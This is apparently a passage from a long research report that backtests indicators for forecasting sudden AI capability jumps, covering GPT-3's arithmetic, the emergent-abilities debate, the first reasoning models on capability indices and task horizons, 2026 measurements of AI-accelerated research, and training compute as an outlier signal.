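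Some abilities hardly appeared at all. Every model smaller than GPT-3 scored at about chance on ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and GPT-3 scored only slightly better, on the hardest part of the test. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on Word in Context, a two-choice test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. No model could reverse the letters of a word.

Addition is the most extreme case. Each model attempted 2,000 three-digit sums and had to give the exact answer:

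| Parameters | Correct answers out of 2,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% |

GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers to the addition problems. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for all 2,000 problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes included failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

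The 13-billion-parameter result was a clue that something was changing, but an insider could not have predicted from it how far the change would go. Extending a line through only the 6.7- and 13-billion results gives 38% for GPT-3 on the percentage scale and more than 99% on the logit scale. The last two models also differ thirteenfold in size, so nobody can tell from these data whether accuracy rose steadily between those sizes or jumped at some point.

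Outsiders had no early sign of GPT-3's arithmetic ability, because Brown and colleagues devised the arithmetic tests themselves and published the results for all eight model sizes together. A forecaster in April 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's loss well without knowing that it would be able to add.

### How loss can miss an ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of that text. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses digits at random has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens. If it learned to add and its loss on them fell to 0.1, its average loss would fall by only 0.0022. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed of a training run changes the loss by about 0.02, roughly nine times as much.

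"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warned in January 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide apparent qualitative changes in capability. It compared this to the way smooth economic growth doesn't show which inventions are behind it. Forecasters therefore had the warning before GPT-3, but they had no way to act on it.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) focus on this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable capabilities. They compare it to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Their examples include GPT-3's performance on addition and DeepMind's Gopher, which scored under 30% on the knowledge test MMLU at every size below six billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. They argue that predictable loss makes it less risky to invest in large models, so developers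 keep building them without knowing what each one will be able to do.

Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can give these models any input, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone asks for it. That is a harder problem for a warning system than an abrupt jump in a curve, because an indicator can only track abilities someone has thought to test.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

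Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual name. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they list more than 20 examples with the compute at which each appeared. Three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 2.3 × 10^22 operations, and four- and five-digit problems at 3.1 × 10^23. They stress that better data or training could lower these thresholds.

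Word in Context is their most useful example for a forecaster. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3 failed the task because of its architecture or training objective, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without changing either, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Flat scores up to GPT-3's size were therefore poor evidence that larger models of the same kind would also fail.

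In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can turn steady improvement into an apparent leap. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get them all right, and its errors are independent:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
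|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% barely changes the final score, but raising it from 90% to 99% lifts the final score from 35% to 90%.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly correct. But multiple-choice scoring also hides progress, because a model gets no credit for giving the right option more probability until that option becomes its first choice. Their own analysis of six tasks supports the critics, since loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They add, however, that this did not allow them to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

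On three-digit addition, accuracy rose from 0.9% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model to 80% for GPT-3. If we treat each sum as three independent digits that all have to be right, the 6.7-billion model got about 21% of digits right, the 13-billion one 44% and GPT-3 93%. That rise is less abrupt, but a straight line through the seven smaller models' digit accuracies still predicts only 46% for GPT-3, or about 10% of whole sums. The conversion is crude, since about half the answers have four digits and the errors are unlikely to be independent. Still, all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to account for the whole surprise.

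Other metrics have similar problems. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines token edit distance, the number of tokens a model would have to change to reach the right answer. On a word-unscrambling task, this measure improved steadily, then levelled off, and was a poor guide to how many answers were exactly right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that continuous metrics remove some jumps but not others.

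The critics are probably right that many sudden abilities have gradual causes. But for a warning system, the score that jumps often matters more than the one that rises gradually, because someone who relies on a ten-step task needs all ten steps to work. The gradual score is useful if it helps predict the jump, and whether it does has to be tested for each task.

### Forecasting abilities in advance

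Owen (2024) tested how well training compute directly predicts benchmark scores. Developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient to make it cheap to run, which makes raw compute figures hard to compare. Owen therefore converted each figure to the least compute that would reach the same loss, an adjustment Pimpale and colleagues later adopted. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), research in this area generally finds that compute predicts aggregate scores, but that scores on single tasks can be noisy. The SuperGLUE and addition forecasts above fit this pattern.

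Performance may improve smoothly with scale on only a minority of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best score that developers can expect to reach with a given amount of compute. It fits S-shaped upper boundaries to the scores of about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. New models that score well above such a boundary suggest that the same compute now produces more capability than before, so the boundary could serve as an indicator that detects such a change, though it would not predict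 one.

Other researchers look for signs of an ability before ordinary tests can detect it. One way is to measure very low success rates precisely. The smallest GPT-3 model answered three sums correctly and the 6.7-billion-parameter model answered 18, which shows some progress, but counts that small are very noisy. PassUntil, a method described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), measures such rates finely enough to predict the chance of solving a given problem from small models.

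Another approach is to train small models on the task itself. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gives models different amounts of extra training on a task and records how this shifts the point at which the ability emerges. It then fits the formula

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the point of emergence, D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. Setting D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt gives a forecast, with an uncertainty interval, for models that get no extra training. This might have worked for GPT-3's addition, but only if someone had thought to study addition.

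Howe (2026) came closest to a real warning system in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicting when an ability would appear during a training run. The ability was induction, or continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. It depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. Across 30 small models with identical settings, the order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they developed induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median lead time was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

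Howe committed to each prediction before collecting the data and then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the component formed in all ten runs in which induction could not develop, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule that also required other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. These results are unusually strong, but they come from small models and an ability whose internal precursors researchers already understood. Nobody knew of a comparable precursor for arithmetic in April 2020.

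Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks AI can already partly do, and badly for those it can't do at all. GPT-3's results mostly support this, though TriviaQA shows that forecasts can also miss on tasks where models already do well. For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil prefers to reason from the computing power and data that a human brain needs, which gives a rough estimate of at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Such reasoning can keep a forecaster from ruling out an ability just because no model has shown it yet, but it is far too coarse to have predicted that a model of GPT-3's size would learn three-digit addition.

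## Capability indices and task horizons around the first reasoning models

The last of the four episodes has much richer data. Analysts can now place more than a hundred language models on one capability scale and about 30 on METR's task-horizon scale. But they built both series after the event, so this backtest uses indicators that nobody could have consulted in September 2024.

### What changed in 2024

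OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Developers train reasoning models like these with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

Writing out long chains of reasoning also takes more computation. Each token takes roughly the same amount, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens for one answer uses about 50 times as much as one that writes 200. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computation per answer arrived within a few months of each other but did not always appear together.

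Much of this was public by the summer of 2024. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better on arithmetic and logic problems when they work step by step. In 2023, OpenAI described how to train a model to check each step of a mathematical solution. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them was trained by reinforcement learning on proofs that software could check. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a secret reasoning project called Strawberry. In August, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind showed that a small model with extra computation per answer could beat one 14 times its size on some problems.

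A careful reader of these results could have concluded that a model like o1 was coming, probably soon. But nobody had a way to forecast from them how large the jump would be, and the same was true of the move-prediction papers in Go.

### Running the index up to September 2024

Epoch AI has published dated scores on its capability index (the ECI) up to late 2025, which are enough for a simple backtest. Each forecast below extends a straight line fitted to all earlier records, starting with GPT-3.5 (March 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024).

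| Release date | New record | Forecast | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128.1 | 127.3 | −0.8 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.0 | 128.3 | +0.3 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 128.3 | 132.3 | +4.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 130.7 | 136.4 | +5.7 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 133.8 | 142.3 | +8.5 |

An alarm that requires a record to beat its forecast by at least five points goes off on o1-mini, so it detects the jump but gives no advance warning. With a four-point threshold, it goes off on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16 weeks before the first reasoning models came out.

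The apparent success of that earlier alarm was probably luck. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro runs from 125.2 to 134.0, which includes the forecast. The date may also be wrong. Epoch AI lists the May and September versions of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, separately and scores them 7.5 points apart, but it has only one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If some of the results behind that entry came from a later version, the record belongs later in the year. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, the next record is Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, just 1.5 points above its forecast. Even if the May score is right, Gemini 1.5 Pro was not a reasoning model, so its score was not evidence that reasoning models were coming.

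By AI Impacts' formula, o1-mini was about four months ahead of the earlier trend, and the full version of o1 was about a year ahead, measured from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both are well short of the two-year threshold proposed earlier for a level shift, so if this episode counts as a jump on the index, it is a change in slope.

The exercise also flatters the indicator, because it cuts off a late-2025 index at each date instead of refitting it.

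### A ratio of 1.95 against a threshold of 2

Ho and colleagues looked for a slope change directly by running the two-line method, which they had tried on simulated data, on the real scores of leading models. Their text puts the breakpoint in April 2024, while the caption of their graph puts it in March. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. They had set the alarm threshold at 2, so the method raised no alarm.

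This result counts as a miss, although hardly anyone who has studied the data doubts that progress sped up. A threshold of 1.9 would have made it a hit, and that change is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Ho and colleagues put the average pace over the whole period at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. If both slopes were known that precisely, the interval for their ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. The actual interval must be wider, because each slope is estimated from only part of the data.

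The threshold of 2 was also poorly suited to detecting a doubling, which was what Ho and colleagues wanted to do. If progress exactly doubles and the estimates scatter evenly around the truth, half of them will be below 2. A method meant to catch most doublings needs a lower threshold, perhaps 1.5, which would produce more false alarms, and these were already common in the simulations. The rule for slope changes suggested earlier in this backtest has the same defect, since it requires the rate to "at least double", and it would narrowly exclude this episode.

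A safer way to report such a test is to give the ratio with its interval and show how the verdict changes across several thresholds. A decision-maker could also respond in stages, for instance by commissioning more evaluations at a ratio of 1.5 and adding safeguards at 2.

Ho and colleagues also made an ordinary forecast by extending the trend in leading models' scores from the start of September 2024. It slightly underestimated scores over the following year. They had deliberately picked the least favourable starting date, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The forecast error was small enough that an analyst who looked at nothing else might have been satisfied with the method.

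A small error on this scale can represent a lot of progress. If the slope from before the break had continued from April 2024 to August 2025, the index would have ended about 0.45 units lower than it did on the faster slope, a difference of roughly ten months of progress at the average rate.

### Four metrics and eight curves

The most thorough study of the acceleration came in April 2026, when Epoch AI compared eight possible curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% task horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

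The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third allowed one breakpoint, but only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI scored the curves with an expanding window. It had decided in advance to rank them by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can make steady progress look faster.

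On three of the four measures, the curves that allowed acceleration fit clearly better than the single line. The best fit overall used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose about two to three times as fast. But several of the upward-bending curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This matters for forecasting because a straight line and a hyperbola can fit the same two years of data and lead to very different predictions for the third year.

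A single line fit the WeirdML scores best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. Another possible explanation is that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, so a small acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers targeted these subjects, and reinforcement learning works well on them because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The agreement among the three measures is also weaker evidence than it appears. Ho and colleagues found that their index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the task horizon, so the two series largely move together, and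 a bias in how people build coding tests could affect both.

The expanding window makes this a better test than a simple fit to the whole record, but it does not show that anyone could have chosen the winning curve in time. The ECI test begins in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models for a forecaster to fit a line to. By the end of that year there were scores from two release dates, which are too few to establish a trend, as in the ImageNet contest.

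### Why the break comes before the models

A breakpoint in March or April 2024 is about five months too early if reasoning models caused the acceleration. The mismatch is probably partly because Ho and colleagues joined their two fitted lines at the breakpoint, so the fit cannot include a sudden step.

A sudden jump in an index can make a fitted breakpoint fall well before the true date. Suppose an index rises by six points a year until September 2024, jumps by five points that month and then rises by 12 points a year. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one in November 2023, ten months before the jump. Scores from the months in between pull the fitted breakpoint later, but may not remove the whole error. With the slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated, a step of only 0.14 units would move the meeting point back by five months. The actual step may well have been that large, because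 o1-mini scored 0.35 units more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 12 weeks earlier. Epoch AI's curve for reasoning models avoids this problem by sorting models by type instead of date, and it includes a step.

Before the break, the ECI record rose by less than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by almost six points in 12 weeks. A fitted breakpoint tends to fall at the end of a flat stretch like this, whatever happens afterwards. GPT-4 may have been unusually good for its time, in which case the rise in spring 2024 was a return to the old trend.

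Another possibility is that better training had already sped up progress before anyone sold a reasoning model. The evidence for this depends on which model the comparison starts from, so an analyst could support either conclusion by choosing the starting model. In the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model without reasoning training, the ECI score rose by 10.6 points, well above the usual pace of about six points a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose by only 5.8 points a year.

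Task horizons point to a later date, October 2024, just after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 40% on task horizons and by 90% on the ECI. The horizon scale has its own distortions, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

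Leading models crossed most of that easy range in 2023 and 2024. Correcting for it would make progress before o1 look slower and later progress look faster by comparison. If Fithian is right, METR's original scale probably understates the acceleration after the first reasoning models.

The flat year before o1 and the jump at o1 seem enough to explain the early breakpoint, though the data can't rule out a contribution from earlier reinforcement learning. The April date is an estimate of when the trend changed, and analysts could make it only with scores from later models, so it does not amount to five months of warning.

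### When the data could have shown it

METR did not publish its task horizons until March 2025. The paper that introduced them already suggested that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which Ho and colleagues convert to a speed-up of 1.75. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He judged that progress was somewhat faster than before, "but not much faster", and said he had seen no very large jumps.

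| Published | Source and measure | Estimated speed-up | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues, task horizons | 1.75× | 6 |
| August 2025 | ryan_greenblatt, task horizons | about 1.5× | 11 |
| Late 2025 | Ho and colleagues, capability index | 1.95× | about 14 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI, reasoning models against others | 2–3× | 19 |

Ho and colleagues' method needed only two or three months in simulations. In reality, the first estimate was published after six months and a thorough one after more than a year and a half. Most of the delay came from building the measures. If the ECI and METR's tasks had already been available, analysts might have seen the change by the end of 2024, when the full version of o1 was 8.5 points above its forecast.

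An alarm in March 2025 would have come too late to warn of the jump at o1 but before most of the faster growth. The highest ECI score rose from about 142 at the end of 2024 to 154 by November 2025.

### The faster progress of 2026

The next acceleration is a better test because the measures already existed and people were watching them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

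Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The published measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, which begins almost exactly at the 2024 breakpoint, and the uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. If both estimates are right, AI was improving about four times as fast in 2026 as before spring 2024, though multiplying ratios from two different indices is very rough.

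The same dispute about steps and slopes returned in early 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous Opus line. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Scores from unreleased models make that reading hard to defend, and including the latest of these scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well. The exercise was informal, but it shows how much the estimated change in slope depends on whether the fit allows a step.

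The public ECI gave a similar signal. Its record score rose by 20 points in the year to November 2026, compared with about 12 points over the preceding 11 months, although these figures are only roughly comparable because Epoch AI changed its method. Still, outsiders had some evidence of faster progress without access to Anthropic's data.

### A second near miss

A threshold of 2 had practical consequences this time because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will strengthen its safeguards, uses it to define dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities progress, or the company expects them to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than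 to growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers of the public report could not tell that the gap was smaller than any plausible margin of error.

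METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, the public learned of it about 16 weeks late. Cotra goes further, interpreting METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

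The indicators had been moving in the right direction before then. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before his November essay, had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Yet METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR dates the start of the faster pace to around October 2025, so a confident public estimate took about 13 months, not much less than in the previous episode. Anthropic's staff presumably had good evidence sooner, but they also decided how much of it to release.

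### Measurements near their ceiling

One reason for the delay is that the tests were running out of difficult tasks. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in the August estimate because its most concrete evaluations had begun to saturate. METR had the same problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks used to estimate its original horizons took people eight hours or less.

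METR (2026) says its intervals had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and widened as models approached the limit. For Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20. Claude Opus 4.6 followed less than three months later, with an estimate of 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours and says the suite could hardly distinguish between levels of capability in that range.

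The interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress even at a doubling time of four months. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, these two results were weak evidence of a change in pace.

A trend across many models is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An alarm based on the doubling time is therefore safer than one that goes off when a model reaches a fixed horizon, such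 as eight hours. But it responds more slowly, because a change in the doubling time only shows up after several new models.

### Tasks that a computer cannot mark

METR's November update includes longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in its title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

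Steady exponential growth in task horizons is hard to reconcile with a doubling of Anthropic's pace on the capability index. The index closely tracks the logarithm of the task horizon, so doubling the pace on the index should roughly halve the horizon's doubling time. Anthropic may have sped up more than other developers, or the horizon data may still be too noisy to show the change.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that capability indices and task horizons both exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared 80% task horizons inferred from ECI scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the measured ones. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

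His comparison uses horizons converted from another index, not METR's direct measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Real projects also involve unclear goals and missing information, which make a model less likely to succeed at any task length. The slower growth is a bigger problem for a warning system than the lower level, because a constant gap would not change the timing of an acceleration. If the gap is widening, the benchmarks could trigger an alarm about a jump that people using AI for everyday research would barely notice.

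## Training compute as a signal across the four episodes

ImageNet error rates, Go ranks and question-answering scores have no common unit, but training compute is counted in operations for every system. An analyst can therefore test it as an indicator across all four episodes. The calculations below use Epoch AI's published table of more than 400 notable models since 2010, which lists each model's date, field and estimated training compute.

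### Measuring an outlier

A model is an outlier if it used far more compute than earlier models would suggest. The first step is to fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of compute against date, using only models that came before the new one. The second is to compare the new model with that line:

outlier score = (log C − log F) ÷ s

C is the new model's compute and F is the forecast from the line. The spread s is the typical distance of the earlier models from the line, calculated by dividing the sum of their squared distances by the number of models minus two, then taking the square root. A score of 2 means the new model is twice the typical distance above the line. If the distances followed a bell curve, about one model in 40 would score 2 or higher by chance.

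AlexNet is a convenient example because the table lists only 15 earlier models. Their compute grew about 4.6-fold a year, and the trend line reaches 6.7 × 10^16 FLOP at the end of September 2012. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17, seven times as much. In base-10 logarithms, the gap is 17.67 − 16.82 = 0.85. Dividing that by the earlier models' spread of 0.81 gives AlexNet a score of about 1.0. Roughly one model in six would score at least that high by chance.

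The published version of this score is reasonable for describing history but does not suit a backtest. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compared each model with others published within two years of it, including later ones. They openly state that they picked out the unusually large models by eye and then chose a threshold, 0.76, that reproduced their selection.

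### Scores for the four episodes

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the trend | Score against all fields | Score against its own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| AlphaGo (Fan Hui version), October 2015 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 490 | 2.0 | too few models |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2,500 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025, in place of o1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

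The table has no estimate for o1. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released four months after o1-preview, is the nearest substitute.

At a threshold of 2, only AlphaGo triggers the alarm. AlphaGo scores 2.04 and GPT-3 scores 1.95, a gap much smaller than the possible error in the compute estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the best-documented figures are accurate to within a factor of three, others to within ten, and the most speculative to within about 31. A threefold error would move AlphaGo's score by 0.36 and GPT-3's by 0.27, so either could fall on the other side of the threshold.

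The compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, has been revised even more. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) put it above 10^23 FLOP and described it as unprecedented. The newer table gives 6.5 × 10^20, less than a hundredth of that, which lowers AlphaGo Zero's score from at least 2.6 to 1.3. The newer figure may leave out the games that the program played against itself, which took most of its compute according to a 2024 Epoch AI analysis of compute trends. Whether the alarm goes off therefore seems to depend on whether the estimate counts those games.

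### Which models to compare with

Comparing systems only within the same field changes little for AlexNet and GPT-3, but it makes the test impossible for AlphaGo, because the table lists only two earlier game-playing systems, too few to measure a spread. A line through those two happens to reach 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP by October 2015, which would put AlphaGo three times above trend instead of 490 times. More data might not have helped, because Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among 13 game-playing systems up to 2022.

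A third option is to compare each model with the largest training runs before it. By that standard none of the four stands out:

- AlexNet was not even a record. A language model from 2007 had used three times as much compute, according to Epoch AI's data on training clusters, and so had Le and colleagues' YouTube-trained network, by a smaller margin, two months before AlexNet.
- AlphaGo used 1.3 times as much as the previous record holder, a language model published ten months earlier.
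- GPT-3 used 2.8 times the previous record. Leading models' compute grew 6.9-fold a year up to mid-2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, the record of October 2019 would have grown to about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the time GPT-3 appeared, slightly more than GPT-3 used.
- DeepSeek-R1 used less than a tenth of the record.

Another weakness of the comparison with all notable models is that its threshold keeps rising, because the table includes many small academic models and a few huge commercial ones, and the gap between them has widened. To score 2, a model needed training compute about 40 times the trend in 2012, 430 times in 2015 and 3,100 times in 2020. GPT-4 scored only 1.8 in March 2023. For warnings about the most capable systems, the largest earlier runs are probably a better comparison, but AlphaGo, the only hit, would then no longer count as one.

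### False alarms

Three large models are often suggested as false alarms: Google's 2016 translation system (GNMT), Microsoft and NVIDIA's language model Megatron-Turing NLG, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the trend | Score against all fields | Score against language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, September 2016 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 1,100 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 470 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
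| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 320 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Only GNMT triggers the alarm, and its score depends on one rough assumption. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", first calculated about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP from the number of chips and the training time. It then multiplied this by 32, because the version Google put into service had learned from 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it only once. Without that adjustment, GNMT would score 1.1. It is also unclear whether the alarm was false. Settling that would require checking the record of translation quality for a jump, using the same rule as for the other episodes.

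GPT-4.5 is a clearer case of a large model without a jump. It scored about five points below o1, released in December 2024, on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But its training compute was not an outlier either. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At four- to fivefold growth a year, training compute would reach between 3 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, more than GPT-4.5 used.

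The full table from AlexNet onwards produces two alarms besides those for GNMT and two versions of AlphaGo. One is for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, which only just reaches the threshold. The other is for SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014 that scores 2.3 and came ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. A backtest that accepted any jump in AI within a year would count SNM-skip's alarm as a correct warning, although the model's training run had nothing to do with Go. Requiring the alarm and the jump to be in the same field would prevent this.

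Lowering the threshold to 1.9 would add GPT-3, an apparent improvement. Lowering it to 1.8 would also add at least four other models, including GPT-4. Nothing known before May 2020 favoured 1.9 over 1.8.

The table probably omits some false alarms too. A model traditionally counted as notable only if it set a benchmark record, was highly cited, had many users or was historically important. An expensive model that met none of these criteria might never have entered the data. Epoch AI now also flags models that cost more than a million dollars to develop, which should capture more of the failures.

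### Jumps without an outlier

AlexNet is the clearest miss. Its compute was high for a vision model but well within the normal range, and Sevilla and colleagues found no visible break in the compute trend around that time. They date the start of faster growth to about 2010, partly because researchers were already training large models on graphics processors by then. Someone who noticed that acceleration would have had reason to expect faster progress in general, but not in image recognition in particular.

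The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, is another example. Epoch AI estimates that the 2017 paper introducing it used 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP of compute, slightly below the trend for all models. In 2018, OpenAI listed it among important recent results that needed only modest compute.

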